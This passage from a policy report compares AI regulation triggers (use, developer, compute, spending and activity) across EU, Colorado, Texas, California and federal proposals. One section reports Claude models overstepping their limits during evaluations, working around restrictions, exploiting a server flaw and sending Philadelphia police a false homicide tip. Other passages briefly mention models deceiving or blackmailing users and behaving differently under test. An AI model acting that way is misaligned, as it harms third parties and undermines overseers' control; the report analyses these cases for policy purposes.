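| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
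| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards that explain how to comply and of many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Both problems come partly from regulating by use, because someone has to define phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" separately for an exam grader, a border scanner and a hiring program.

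Many existing systems will stay exempt for longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendments clarify that selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. The software company could therefore sell one copy just before the deadline and thousands afterwards. It would lose the exemption if it significantly redesigned the program, so it would have a reason to keep selling an old and possibly biased version.

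### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats groups of people.

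The law never took effect. CFO Dive reports that officials, including Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, worried that it would harm innovation and competition. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it in April 2026, arguing among other things that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, about two months before the law was due to start. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

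| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated decision-making technology |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None of its own, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| After a decision against someone | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | A plain description within 30 days, correction of data and human review |
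| Start date | 30 June 2026, never reached | 1 January 2027 |

xAI's pending lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new trigger avoids the argument over what counts as AI. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output, such as a score, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The hand-built credit scorecard that may fall outside the EU's definition of AI seems to meet this one. A lender could not escape it by paying an analyst to redraw the scorecard's bands. Colorado instead limits the law by the decision involved. The technology must "materially influence" someone's access to things like a job, a loan or health care,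 or the terms they get.

The new obligations are weaker at finding discrimination. Suppose the hiring program gives women slightly lower scores than equally qualified men. Each rejected woman can ask what role the program played, correct her data and have a person reconsider her application. But she couldn't see the pattern in her own file, only by comparing the scores of many men and women. A yearly impact assessment might have revealed it. The new law relies more on existing discrimination law and sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers. It also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

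### The Texas job advertisement

Rules that apply by use can cover a wide range of AI when their definitions are loose, as a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, shows. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made certain decisions about consumers, including in employment. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the bill as the most prominent American proposal of its type and count at least a dozen states where legislators had proposed the same basic framework.

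The bill's definition of "decision" included anything that could materially affect a person's access to an opportunity or its terms. Ball and Ramakrishnan apply this to an employer that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The employer might therefore need an impact assessment to post the job, or even to ask a chatbot for help writing the job description.

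Their example is flawed because the employer is a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted businesses that counted as small under federal rules. The argument still works for a larger employer. Regulating the advertisement is also less absurd than they suggest. An algorithm that shows a warehouse job almost entirely to men can keep women out before anyone reads an application, and the EU deliberately put targeted job advertising in Annex III. The chatbot example is more persuasive, since a better-worded paragraph rarely determines who gets a job.

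The EU lists specific hiring steps, while HB 1709 described an effect and left courts to decide how small a step could have that effect. The bill had stalled by mid-March 2025. Later that year Texas passed a narrower law, HB 149, which mainly forbids developing or deploying AI with certain harmful intentions, such as unlawful discrimination. Because it depends on intent, the law does not cover an employer who just posts a vacancy, but it also does not cover one whose program discriminates without anyone intending it.

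### Intended use in medical-device law

Medical regulators have much more experience with rules based on use. In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts devices in three classes by intended use and risk. Elastic bandages are in class I and pacemakers are in class III. Class III devices normally need full approval before sale.

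Under this system, the same hardware can be regulated for one use and not for another. A watch that tracks sleep to encourage healthy habits is not normally a regulated device. But Samsung needed the FDA's authorisation, which it received in 2024, for its watch to look for signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops. The apnoea feature is riskier because a user who is wrongly told that nothing is wrong may not see a doctor.

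EU law classifies medical software by the decisions it informs. Software that supports diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For example, software that guides emergency treatment for a stroke would be in class III. This comes close to classifying by risk, because the intended use shows who will be exposed to an error and how bad the result could be.

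Makers could try to avoid regulation by declaring a harmless purpose, so the FDA also looks at a product's design, advertising and the circumstances of its sale. But doctors may use a device for purposes its maker never declared, and the intended use does not change merely because the maker knows this. This is tolerable partly because a trained doctor decides how to use the device on a patient. A person who describes chest pain to a general chatbot at home has no such protection, and the chatbot's maker may never have claimed that it could diagnose anything.

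### Why context matters

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the best-known argument for looking beyond the model. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might contain only a reminder about a deadline and a link to a document. The harm is in the document, which the model that wrote the email had no access to. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

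The same holds for many other tasks. A chatbot cannot detect whether an essay is someone's homework, and most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, where attackers use its output. The defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which stop a bad email whether a person or a machine wrote it.

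They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person in the picture agreed. The EU's new ban deals with this problem outside the model by requiring a company that sells a system for making intimate images to provide a way to collect and demonstrate consent.

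If harm depends on context, regulators who know the context should be good at preventing it. A medical regulator knows how many missed tumours are too many, and an aviation regulator knows what pilots do when an instrument fails. Lawmakers have partly accepted this. The EU's 2026 amendments moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into machinery law, although the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into that law by August 2028. Colorado's new statute makes allowances for insurers, lenders, health-care bodies and medical-device makers that are already subject to other rules.

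However, the essay supports use-based rules less fully than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, a duty that would fall on developers and cloud companies, not on the businesses that use AI. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply by Cullen O'Keefe (2024), argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

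Newer systems strengthen O'Keefe's position. The phishing argument works because the model is asked for only a small, innocent part of the crime. A model that takes over a simulated corporate network, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did, carries out nearly all of an attack. It may still be unable to tell a criminal from a security tester hired by the network's owner, but far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for a whole attack than for an email. Blocking requests for whole attacks in the model therefore hinders far fewer honest users.

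### Uses that nobody listed

A list of uses works best for systems that do one thing, such as a program built to score loan applications, because their uses are predictable. People keep finding new uses for general-purpose models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators, most of whom are not AI specialists, can foresee which ones will matter. They also worry that rules written for today's uses will be based on today's ways of working, and so discourage better ones.

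The Commission must review the EU's list, Annex III, every year, and can add uses by delegated act only if they fall within the eight existing areas and are about as risky as those already listed. Chatbots sold as companions for lonely people fit none of these areas, so the Commission could not add them by itself even if they turned out to do serious harm. Parliament and the member states would have to change the Act, and they could also use the occasion to postpone it, as they did in the last set of changes.

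Criminals pose a different problem because they ignore declared purposes. The Commission's draft guidelines distinguish a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse, but it does not make a system high-risk. If a gang uses a coding assistant to attack a hospital, the assistant stays outside the high-risk tier even if its maker could have predicted the attack. The attack is a crime, as is a government's use of chlorine as a weapon, but chemical law also has toxicity classes and storage limits that apply before anyone misuses the gas.

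### Faults that users cannot see

Use-based rules also assume that somebody close to the use can notice a problem and fix it. That is often true of a hiring program. The supermarket chain can compare the people it rejected with the people it hired. But some faults form during training and appear only in rare situations. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an AI system that deceives or blackmails its own users. Requiring those users to manage the risk makes little sense when they are the ones harmed and cannot inspect the model.

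The AI Act partly meets this objection by putting most technical duties on providers. But the provider of a hiring program may have built it on another company's model. The 2026 amendments require suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider. Suppliers can only pass on what they know, though. Even specialist evaluators have trouble telling whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, and a supermarket's personnel department cannot tell.

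Compliance work is also spread widely. If 5,000 employers use the same hiring program and each spends 20 hours a year on its duties, together they spend 100,000 hours, roughly the working year of 55 people. Some of this work is useful, because only an employer can check how the program treats its own applicants, but much of it may be repetition, with thousands of personnel managers writing similar descriptions of a model that none of them understands. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some firms to avoid AI altogether and others to leave every decision about it to senior managers, which would discourage staff from experimenting. They would rather regulate the largest developers.

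Critics of use-based rules accept that impact assessments could be reasonable for an insurer or a bank that uses AI to decide on claims or loans. They mainly object to relying on such rules to address the dangers of the most capable models, a problem the drafters of Annex III of the EU AI Act were not trying to solve. The EU has also reduced the burden on smaller firms, which may file simpler technical documents and run quality controls suited to their size.

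### A false tip to the police

A rule about how businesses and public bodies use AI can miss harm that occurs while a developer is testing a model or using it internally. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed several cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required payment or a token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

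In one case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip suggesting it had seen someone near the scene. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

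Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It also began changing its training, notified the agencies concerned and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September.

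None of the use-based rules seems to fit the false tip. Annex III includes law enforcement among its eight areas, but lists only uses by the authorities themselves. The high-risk rules would cover a police force that used AI to judge the reliability of evidence, but not a company whose AI sent the police false evidence. Colorado's law applies only when there is a decision about someone's access to a job, a loan or another listed benefit. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months, but no customer was using it here. It was filling in forms on random web pages as a test, not as a product with an intended purpose.

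A rule for AI that acts on other people's websites might well be a good addition to the law. It would have to cover testing as well as commercial use, but the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but the Act's detailed rules for them concern high-risk systems. Ordinary criminal law is an awkward substitute, because an offence such as making a false report usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at Anthropic meant to mislead the police.

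The harm in this case was slight, so the incident is weak evidence that use-based rules leave a large danger unregulated. It is better evidence about who can notice such harm. The police had the tip on file for almost twelve weeks without knowing that a machine had written it, and only Anthropic had the logs needed to find out.

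## AI rules that apply by developer, and rules that combine triggers

Only Anthropic could find out that its model had sent the false tip to the police. An *entity-based rule* targets the company in that position. It applies because of features of the developer, such as its revenue or research spending, and can cover everything the developer does with AI, whether or not a particular model is large, dangerous or on sale. Neither the EU nor the American states with frontier laws use a developer test alone, but California and the main federal proposals combine one with other tests.

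### Banks and medicines

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based rules by comparing how American regulators treat drugs and banks. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time. A drug takes years to develop, and once a pill has left the factory, nothing the company does will normally make it more dangerous. A bank's products, however, depend on its daily operations, and a failure in its internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Regulators therefore largely supervise the bank itself, and its size helps determine which requirements it faces.

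Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on its system while attackers look for jailbreaks, hide instructions on web pages where an AI agent will read them, or plant malicious text in the training data. Any of these attacks could cause widespread damage even if the model passed every test before release, so the developer has to keep watching for them.

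The comparison works well for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers. An open-weight model is more like the pill, because the developer can't change or recall it once people have downloaded it. But unlike a pill, a downloaded model can be made more dangerous by other people.

### The billion-dollar trigger

The paper's sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration. Legislators could choose another sum or count only spending on computing power.

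A company knows roughly what it spends, so a start-up with a budget of $50 million can be sure that the law does not apply to it. A spending trigger also keeps working when methods change. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, but a spending trigger would have covered OpenAI whatever kind of model it built.

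Lawmakers would also have less need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend their models. A law that requires a safety report for each new model may require one after every small adjustment, or miss an adjustment that matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities or tendencies it finds in its models, and report major decisions in between. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also suggests regulating developers or "model families", because two models fine-tuned from the same base often behave alike, so testing both may be redundant.

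The trigger still depends on a definition of AI. The sample statute counts only research on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at or above the level of typical human cognition. Someone would have to decide whether a carmaker's research on self-driving counts. Accountants would also have to divide the cost of chips that serve customers during the day and train models at night. For a company near the $1 billion line, these disputes would matter as much as disputes over synthetic data do near a compute threshold.

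### Dangers outside the model

Some dangers would not show up in a test of any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems a developer relies on for safety, perhaps after the developer had quietly removed the internal checks meant to prevent this.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, yet the agent could query the weaker model and act on the answers. Dozens of small models working in parallel might also do what a large one can, even though each took little compute to train.

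Their example of internal deployment is a developer that uses its own model to trade on financial markets, which it can do without releasing anything to customers. The danger depends on the model, but also on the trading strategy, the staff and the other software involved.

These examples support company-wide obligations more clearly than they support a company-based trigger. A law could apply to any developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and require it to protect its secrets, vet its staff and monitor internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this design would bring many of the same benefits and call it a sensible intermediate step. It still wouldn't cover a company that worked only with small models.

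They leave the obligations open. A light law might only require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for high-stakes decisions. The strictest model they mention is nuclear power regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

### Evasion and proliferation

A developer could try to escape a spending test by splitting itself up, for example by dividing $1.2 billion of spending among four subsidiaries with $300 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know this tactic. Company law sometimes lets judges look behind a subsidiary to its owner, labour law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. Few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so officials would probably notice if one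 of them split up.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to firms that spend far less than the threshold. If one of these firms could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover it. They answer that the rule would still be necessary because the leading firms would pose distinctive risks. That may be true, but it doesn't address the objection that the rule would not be enough.

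They consider a separate entity-based rule for the firms behind the frontier, which would work only while there were few such firms. They also consider restricting who may possess or use powerful models, but warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are most confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They admit that they have no "very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining risks.

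### Small firms, open models and foreign developers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group published a few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, advised against generic tests of the developer, such as headcount. A headcount test could exclude Anthropic or OpenAI, which are small by some conventional measures, and include a huge company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. A test of AI research spending avoids both mistakes, but it could still miss a small developer that produces a hugely influential model, as the report says DeepSeek did.

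Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an earlier version of that report, preferred compute combined with other measures. They argued that the special difficulties of foundation models come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call entity-based rules "a foundational layer rather than a standalone solution", and warn that licensing could favour established companies and that internal governance could turn into box-ticking. They have some stake in the question, since nine of the eleven work at Google DeepMind, which such a rule would presumably cover. Ball now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, though his paper came first.

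The weakness of entity-based rules is clearest when a start-up distils a stronger model. The start-up might spend $5 million to obtain much of an ability that cost the original developer hundreds of millions. An entity-based rule would not apply to the start-up, but it could require the original developer to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. This monitoring would help only before the copying happens.

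Responsibility for an open-weight model is split among the original developer, the companies that host its files and the people who modify it. Goemans and colleagues consider entity-based rules poorly suited to such models. Rules could require a large developer to assess a model's dangers before publishing it, but after release, the people best able to increase those dangers may be a few students using rented chips.

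Regulators have trouble getting evidence about foreign developers as well as exercising power over them. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, so its total spending was certainly higher, but an American official has no easy way to find out how much higher. Anyone can download the model and test its capabilities, so a capability trigger would be easier to apply to DeepSeek than a spending trigger, even if a fine were equally hard to collect under either.

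### California's two lines

California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a revenue test. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer counts as a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds.

| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
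|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Basic transparency report, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | The same duties, plus a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Has not | No duties as a frontier developer | No duties as a frontier developer |

This combination addresses the California working group's concern about large companies in other industries. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties as a frontier developer unless it trains a frontier model. Counting affiliates also prevents a rich parent company from avoiding these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

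According to a California Assembly analysis, a committee first set the revenue threshold at $100 million to protect start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators raised it to $500 million while narrowing the bill to answer opponents, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Critics still argued that the law could burden small firms and entrench the largest ones. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2025) that such fears were "overblown", because training on this scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

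Woodside's answer is convincing for small firms, but revenue is a strange measure of danger. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, trained one of the world's most capable models and sold nothing would have only the basic duties. The test also lags, so a company that earned $10 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also relays the worry that companies may arrange their training runs or corporate structure to stay just below one of the thresholds.

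Whether a law joins two tests with "and" or "or" determines which kind of error it produces. California applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a compute test *and* a revenue test, which spares more harmless developers but misses more dangerous ones. The EU applies its heavier duties to a general-purpose model if its compute passes the threshold *or* the Commission designates it, which has the opposite effect.

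### Two federal blueprints

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law that would also apply only when a developer meets two conditions. The developer must have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and must have spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models.

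The spending test adds little while a training run of that size costs more than $100 million by itself, but it will matter more as computing gets cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations someday cost $60 million, the law would not cover a firm that trained one such model and little else, although its model might be as capable as those the law first covered. A company could also leave the law's scope by cutting its training budget, even while millions of people still used its old model.

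ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, and should eventually replace it with a workable definition based on capabilities. One candidate is the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Like the EU's test of "high-impact capabilities", it would stop covering a model once rivals were far enough ahead, even if the model was still dangerous.

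ARI's plan also requires more than California's law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) said that California had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Under the August plan, government examiners would test models and inspect safety practices, including for models a company uses only internally. Named officials could halt a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Anthropic had no such protection when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

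OpenAI took a different approach in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would turn the three state laws into a federal framework and stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated edition from the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through it clause by clause. The plan attaches different duties to different triggers:

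- Large frontier developers would hire an independent auditor every year.
- The most capable models would undergo a government evaluation before public release.
- Developers above certain capability thresholds would undergo periodic outside assessments, which would look first at internal deployments and at how far AI was speeding up its own development.

This ties each duty to the feature that makes it necessary. A yearly audit is enough for a company's safety culture, which changes slowly, while a new model may need testing next week. But the plan does not define the thresholds. Khan warns that the evaluation and audit requirements could impose an entry cost on a start-up about to join the frontier group, depending on where the thresholds are set and who pays.

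The evaluation would also have limited force, because the government's evaluators could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan objects that the rule would therefore constrain developers least when the evaluators were busiest. Incident reporting would also be incomplete for open-weight models, because a developer cannot report incidents involving copies it cannot observe.

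### Compute used to improve AI

Other proposals would regulate an activity, the use of computing power to make AI more capable. Such an *activity-based rule* would apply to research inside a company even if no single model passed a threshold and no product resulted. Interest grew after July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

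*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) gives the most detailed version. Each company would log its computing work in chip-hours, recording who ran each job, on which chips and for what purpose. AI and human reviewers would then sort the work into "capabilities" and other uses. Capabilities work includes experimenting with better algorithms, generating training data, training stronger models, and using AI internally to help with any of these. The company would publish each category's share of its chip-hours, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

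In one illustration, an unrestricted company devotes 66 percent of its compute to capabilities work. Under a slowdown, that share falls to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. Because the company keeps using its chips and earning money from them, it might resist this less than it would resist a ban on large training runs.

Deciding what counts as capabilities work is the hard part. A study of why a model makes mistakes may improve both its safety and its skill. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline. A company could also mislabel projects or move research to computers outside the audit. Dean and Larsen argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

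An error of 6 percent may be tolerable for measuring a general slowdown, but it could leave a large training run undetected. If the error is 6 percent of all the chips at a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s, it amounts to 60,000 chips. At half their peak speed, these could complete a 10²⁶-FLOP training run in about 39 days.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests a conditional version. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would face incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as to serving customers and building applications, only if it passed a threshold. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for starting with domestic regulation and later expanding it into international coordination.

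An activity-based rule still needs another trigger to determine who must keep the logs, because requiring them of every university laboratory would be absurd. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies begin by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, so the disclosures would at first apply only to developers above California's compute and revenue thresholds. ARI would likewise require its covered developers to file confidential quarterly reports on automated research, including how much compute goes to autonomous work and what share of the results a person checks. Developers would have to file another report within four business days of a major change.

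### A cheap filter before an expensive test

Many of these designs apply their tests in sequence. A regulator uses an easily measured proxy to choose whom to examine, then a more demanding test to decide what they must do. Europe's major-accident law, for example, uses tonnage to identify the sites whose operators must study the dangers. For AI, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as the first filter, followed by capability tests, which track risk more closely.

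The order matters because, as the California working group explains, a rule about choosing training data safely is of little use if the developer learns only after finishing the model that the rule applies. A test based on a model's effect on society would come even later, after release.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a proper capability test costs $1 million. A compute filter picks out 50 models for testing.

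| Invented example | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Selected by the compute filter | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Above the threshold in the capability test | 15 | 2 | 17 |

Testing every model would cost $1 billion, while testing only the selected ones costs $50 million. Only two harmless models end up with heavy duties, but five dangerous models avoid them. One of the five passed the capability test. The other four were never tested, so improving the test would not help find them.

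A random check would not help much either. If officials also tested 20 of the 950 unselected models, they would have about an 8 percent chance of picking any of the four. They would do better with information about where to look, such as an incident report, a tip from an employee or an alert from the EU's scientific panel.

Applying triggers in sequence can also remove models from a law's scope. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a law might exempt a model that has not materially contributed to a specific risk after months of use, or that people no longer use. They also suggest that the statute state its purpose, so that an agency could update the thresholds without extending a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots.

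### Five systems under four triggers

Five invented systems show how the rules in force or already enacted fit together:

- The largest closed model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its developer earns billions of dollars a year and sells access in the United States and Europe.
- A start-up with little revenue distilled a small closed model from it, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small model keeps most of the large one's hacking ability.
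- A small firm took another company's open-weight model, which had needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and fine-tuned it on biological data with a further 10²² FLOP.
- A small software company sells a simple hiring classifier that learned from past decisions and rejects low-scoring applicants.
- Inside a large developer, thousands of agents design and run AI experiments. They use an unreleased model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

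The developer column uses California's revenue line, which works only together with its compute line.

| System | Compute | Capability | Use | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest closed model | Yes, under the EU AI Act and SB 53 | Probably, under the voluntary US framework | Only when someone uses it for a listed purpose | Yes, under SB 53 |
| Distilled hacking model | Only the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models | Possibly, if the EU designates it | No | No |
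| Biology model | Not the small firm, though the EU covers the original developer | No | No | No |
| Hiring classifier | No | No | Yes, under Colorado law from January 2027 and the AI Act from December 2027 | No |
| Unreleased research agents | Yes under SB 53, unclear in the EU | No | No | Yes, under SB 53 |

The largest model is the easy case because size, ability and money go together. Its capability entry is still uncertain, because the White House keeps its definition of a covered model secret and attaches no mandatory duties to it.

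The distilled model is below both the European and American compute thresholds for the most capable models. The Commission could still designate it, but would have to learn of its hacking ability and show that its capabilities or impact matched those of much larger models. The American framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, and a slightly weaker copy may not qualify. Attacking computers is not a listed use, and the start-up's revenue is far below $500 million.

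If the large developer had distilled the model itself, SB 53 would cover the company, but the small model still would not count as a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover the company's work on both models. This is a clear advantage over California's design, but only when the developer does its own distilling.

The biology model fits these rules worst. To become its provider in the EU, the small firm would have to use more than a third of the original compute, about 1,700 times what it used. The model's total training compute is about half of California's threshold. The American framework excludes open models, and the executive order behind it concerns hacking. Yet Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

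Only the use-based rules apply to the hiring classifier, and that seems right. The classifier could treat thousands of applicants unfairly, so a check for bias might help the people it rejects. A frontier safety framework would waste its developer's time, because the classifier could not attack a power station.

California's law can reach the research agents because it combines its tests with duties that cover internal use. As PolicyRisk explains, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another written schedule. It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers the agents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, but a recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.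 None of the use-based rules lists AI research among the uses it covers.

### What still gets through

Under all four triggers combined, the distilled model has light duties and the small biology firm has none. Adding a trigger helps only if it catches models that the others miss. If two triggers each missed 20 percent of dangerous models independently, a law that applied when either was met would miss only 4 percent. But developers with small budgets usually train small models, so compute and spending triggers tend to miss the same models.

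Ansari cites the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways a developer can reach frontier ability while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, or using more compute for inference. A developer could use many of these methods for far less than $1 billion, so a spending test would miss them too.

One remedy is to keep some duties attached to a model when it passes to another developer. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that one set of paperwork could cover near-identical models, while rules meant to prevent a specific danger may have to extend to modified and distilled versions. New York's original bill covered distilled models. Proving where a model came from is difficult, especially if the start-up deletes its records.

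Lawmakers could also regulate who has access to a capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing frameworks specify what developers should do as capability rises but hardly address who may obtain that capability. It proposes using the same thresholds to assign tiers of access. This could reserve a closed model's strongest hacking capabilities for verified defenders, but it cannot restrict an open model that people have already downloaded.

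For the biology model, the best remaining checkpoint may be outside AI. Goemans and colleagues point to a US plan requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A supplier can refuse a dangerous sequence without knowing which model, if any, helped the customer design it. Screening doesn't address hacking, and a buyer without federal funding may find a supplier that doesn't screen.

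### The cost of overlap

From January 2027, the developer of the largest closed model will face frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as well as the AI Act, and the White House may ask for early access to its next model. More rules apply if customers use the model for hiring.

Some of this overlap is useful. California can learn about risky internal use that a European regulator might not see, and two regulators are less likely than one to miss a fault. But much of the work is repetition. Suppose four governments each require a report that takes 500 hours of expert time, and 400 of those hours go on material common to all four. Writing four separate reports takes 2,000 hours. Writing the common material once and adding a 100-hour supplement for each government takes 800.

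Small differences in wording make sharing harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two states could use the same compute threshold but disagree about whether failed training runs count, so a model might be covered in one state and not the other. Khan finds that the laws and voluntary schemes OpenAI wants to build on use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats.

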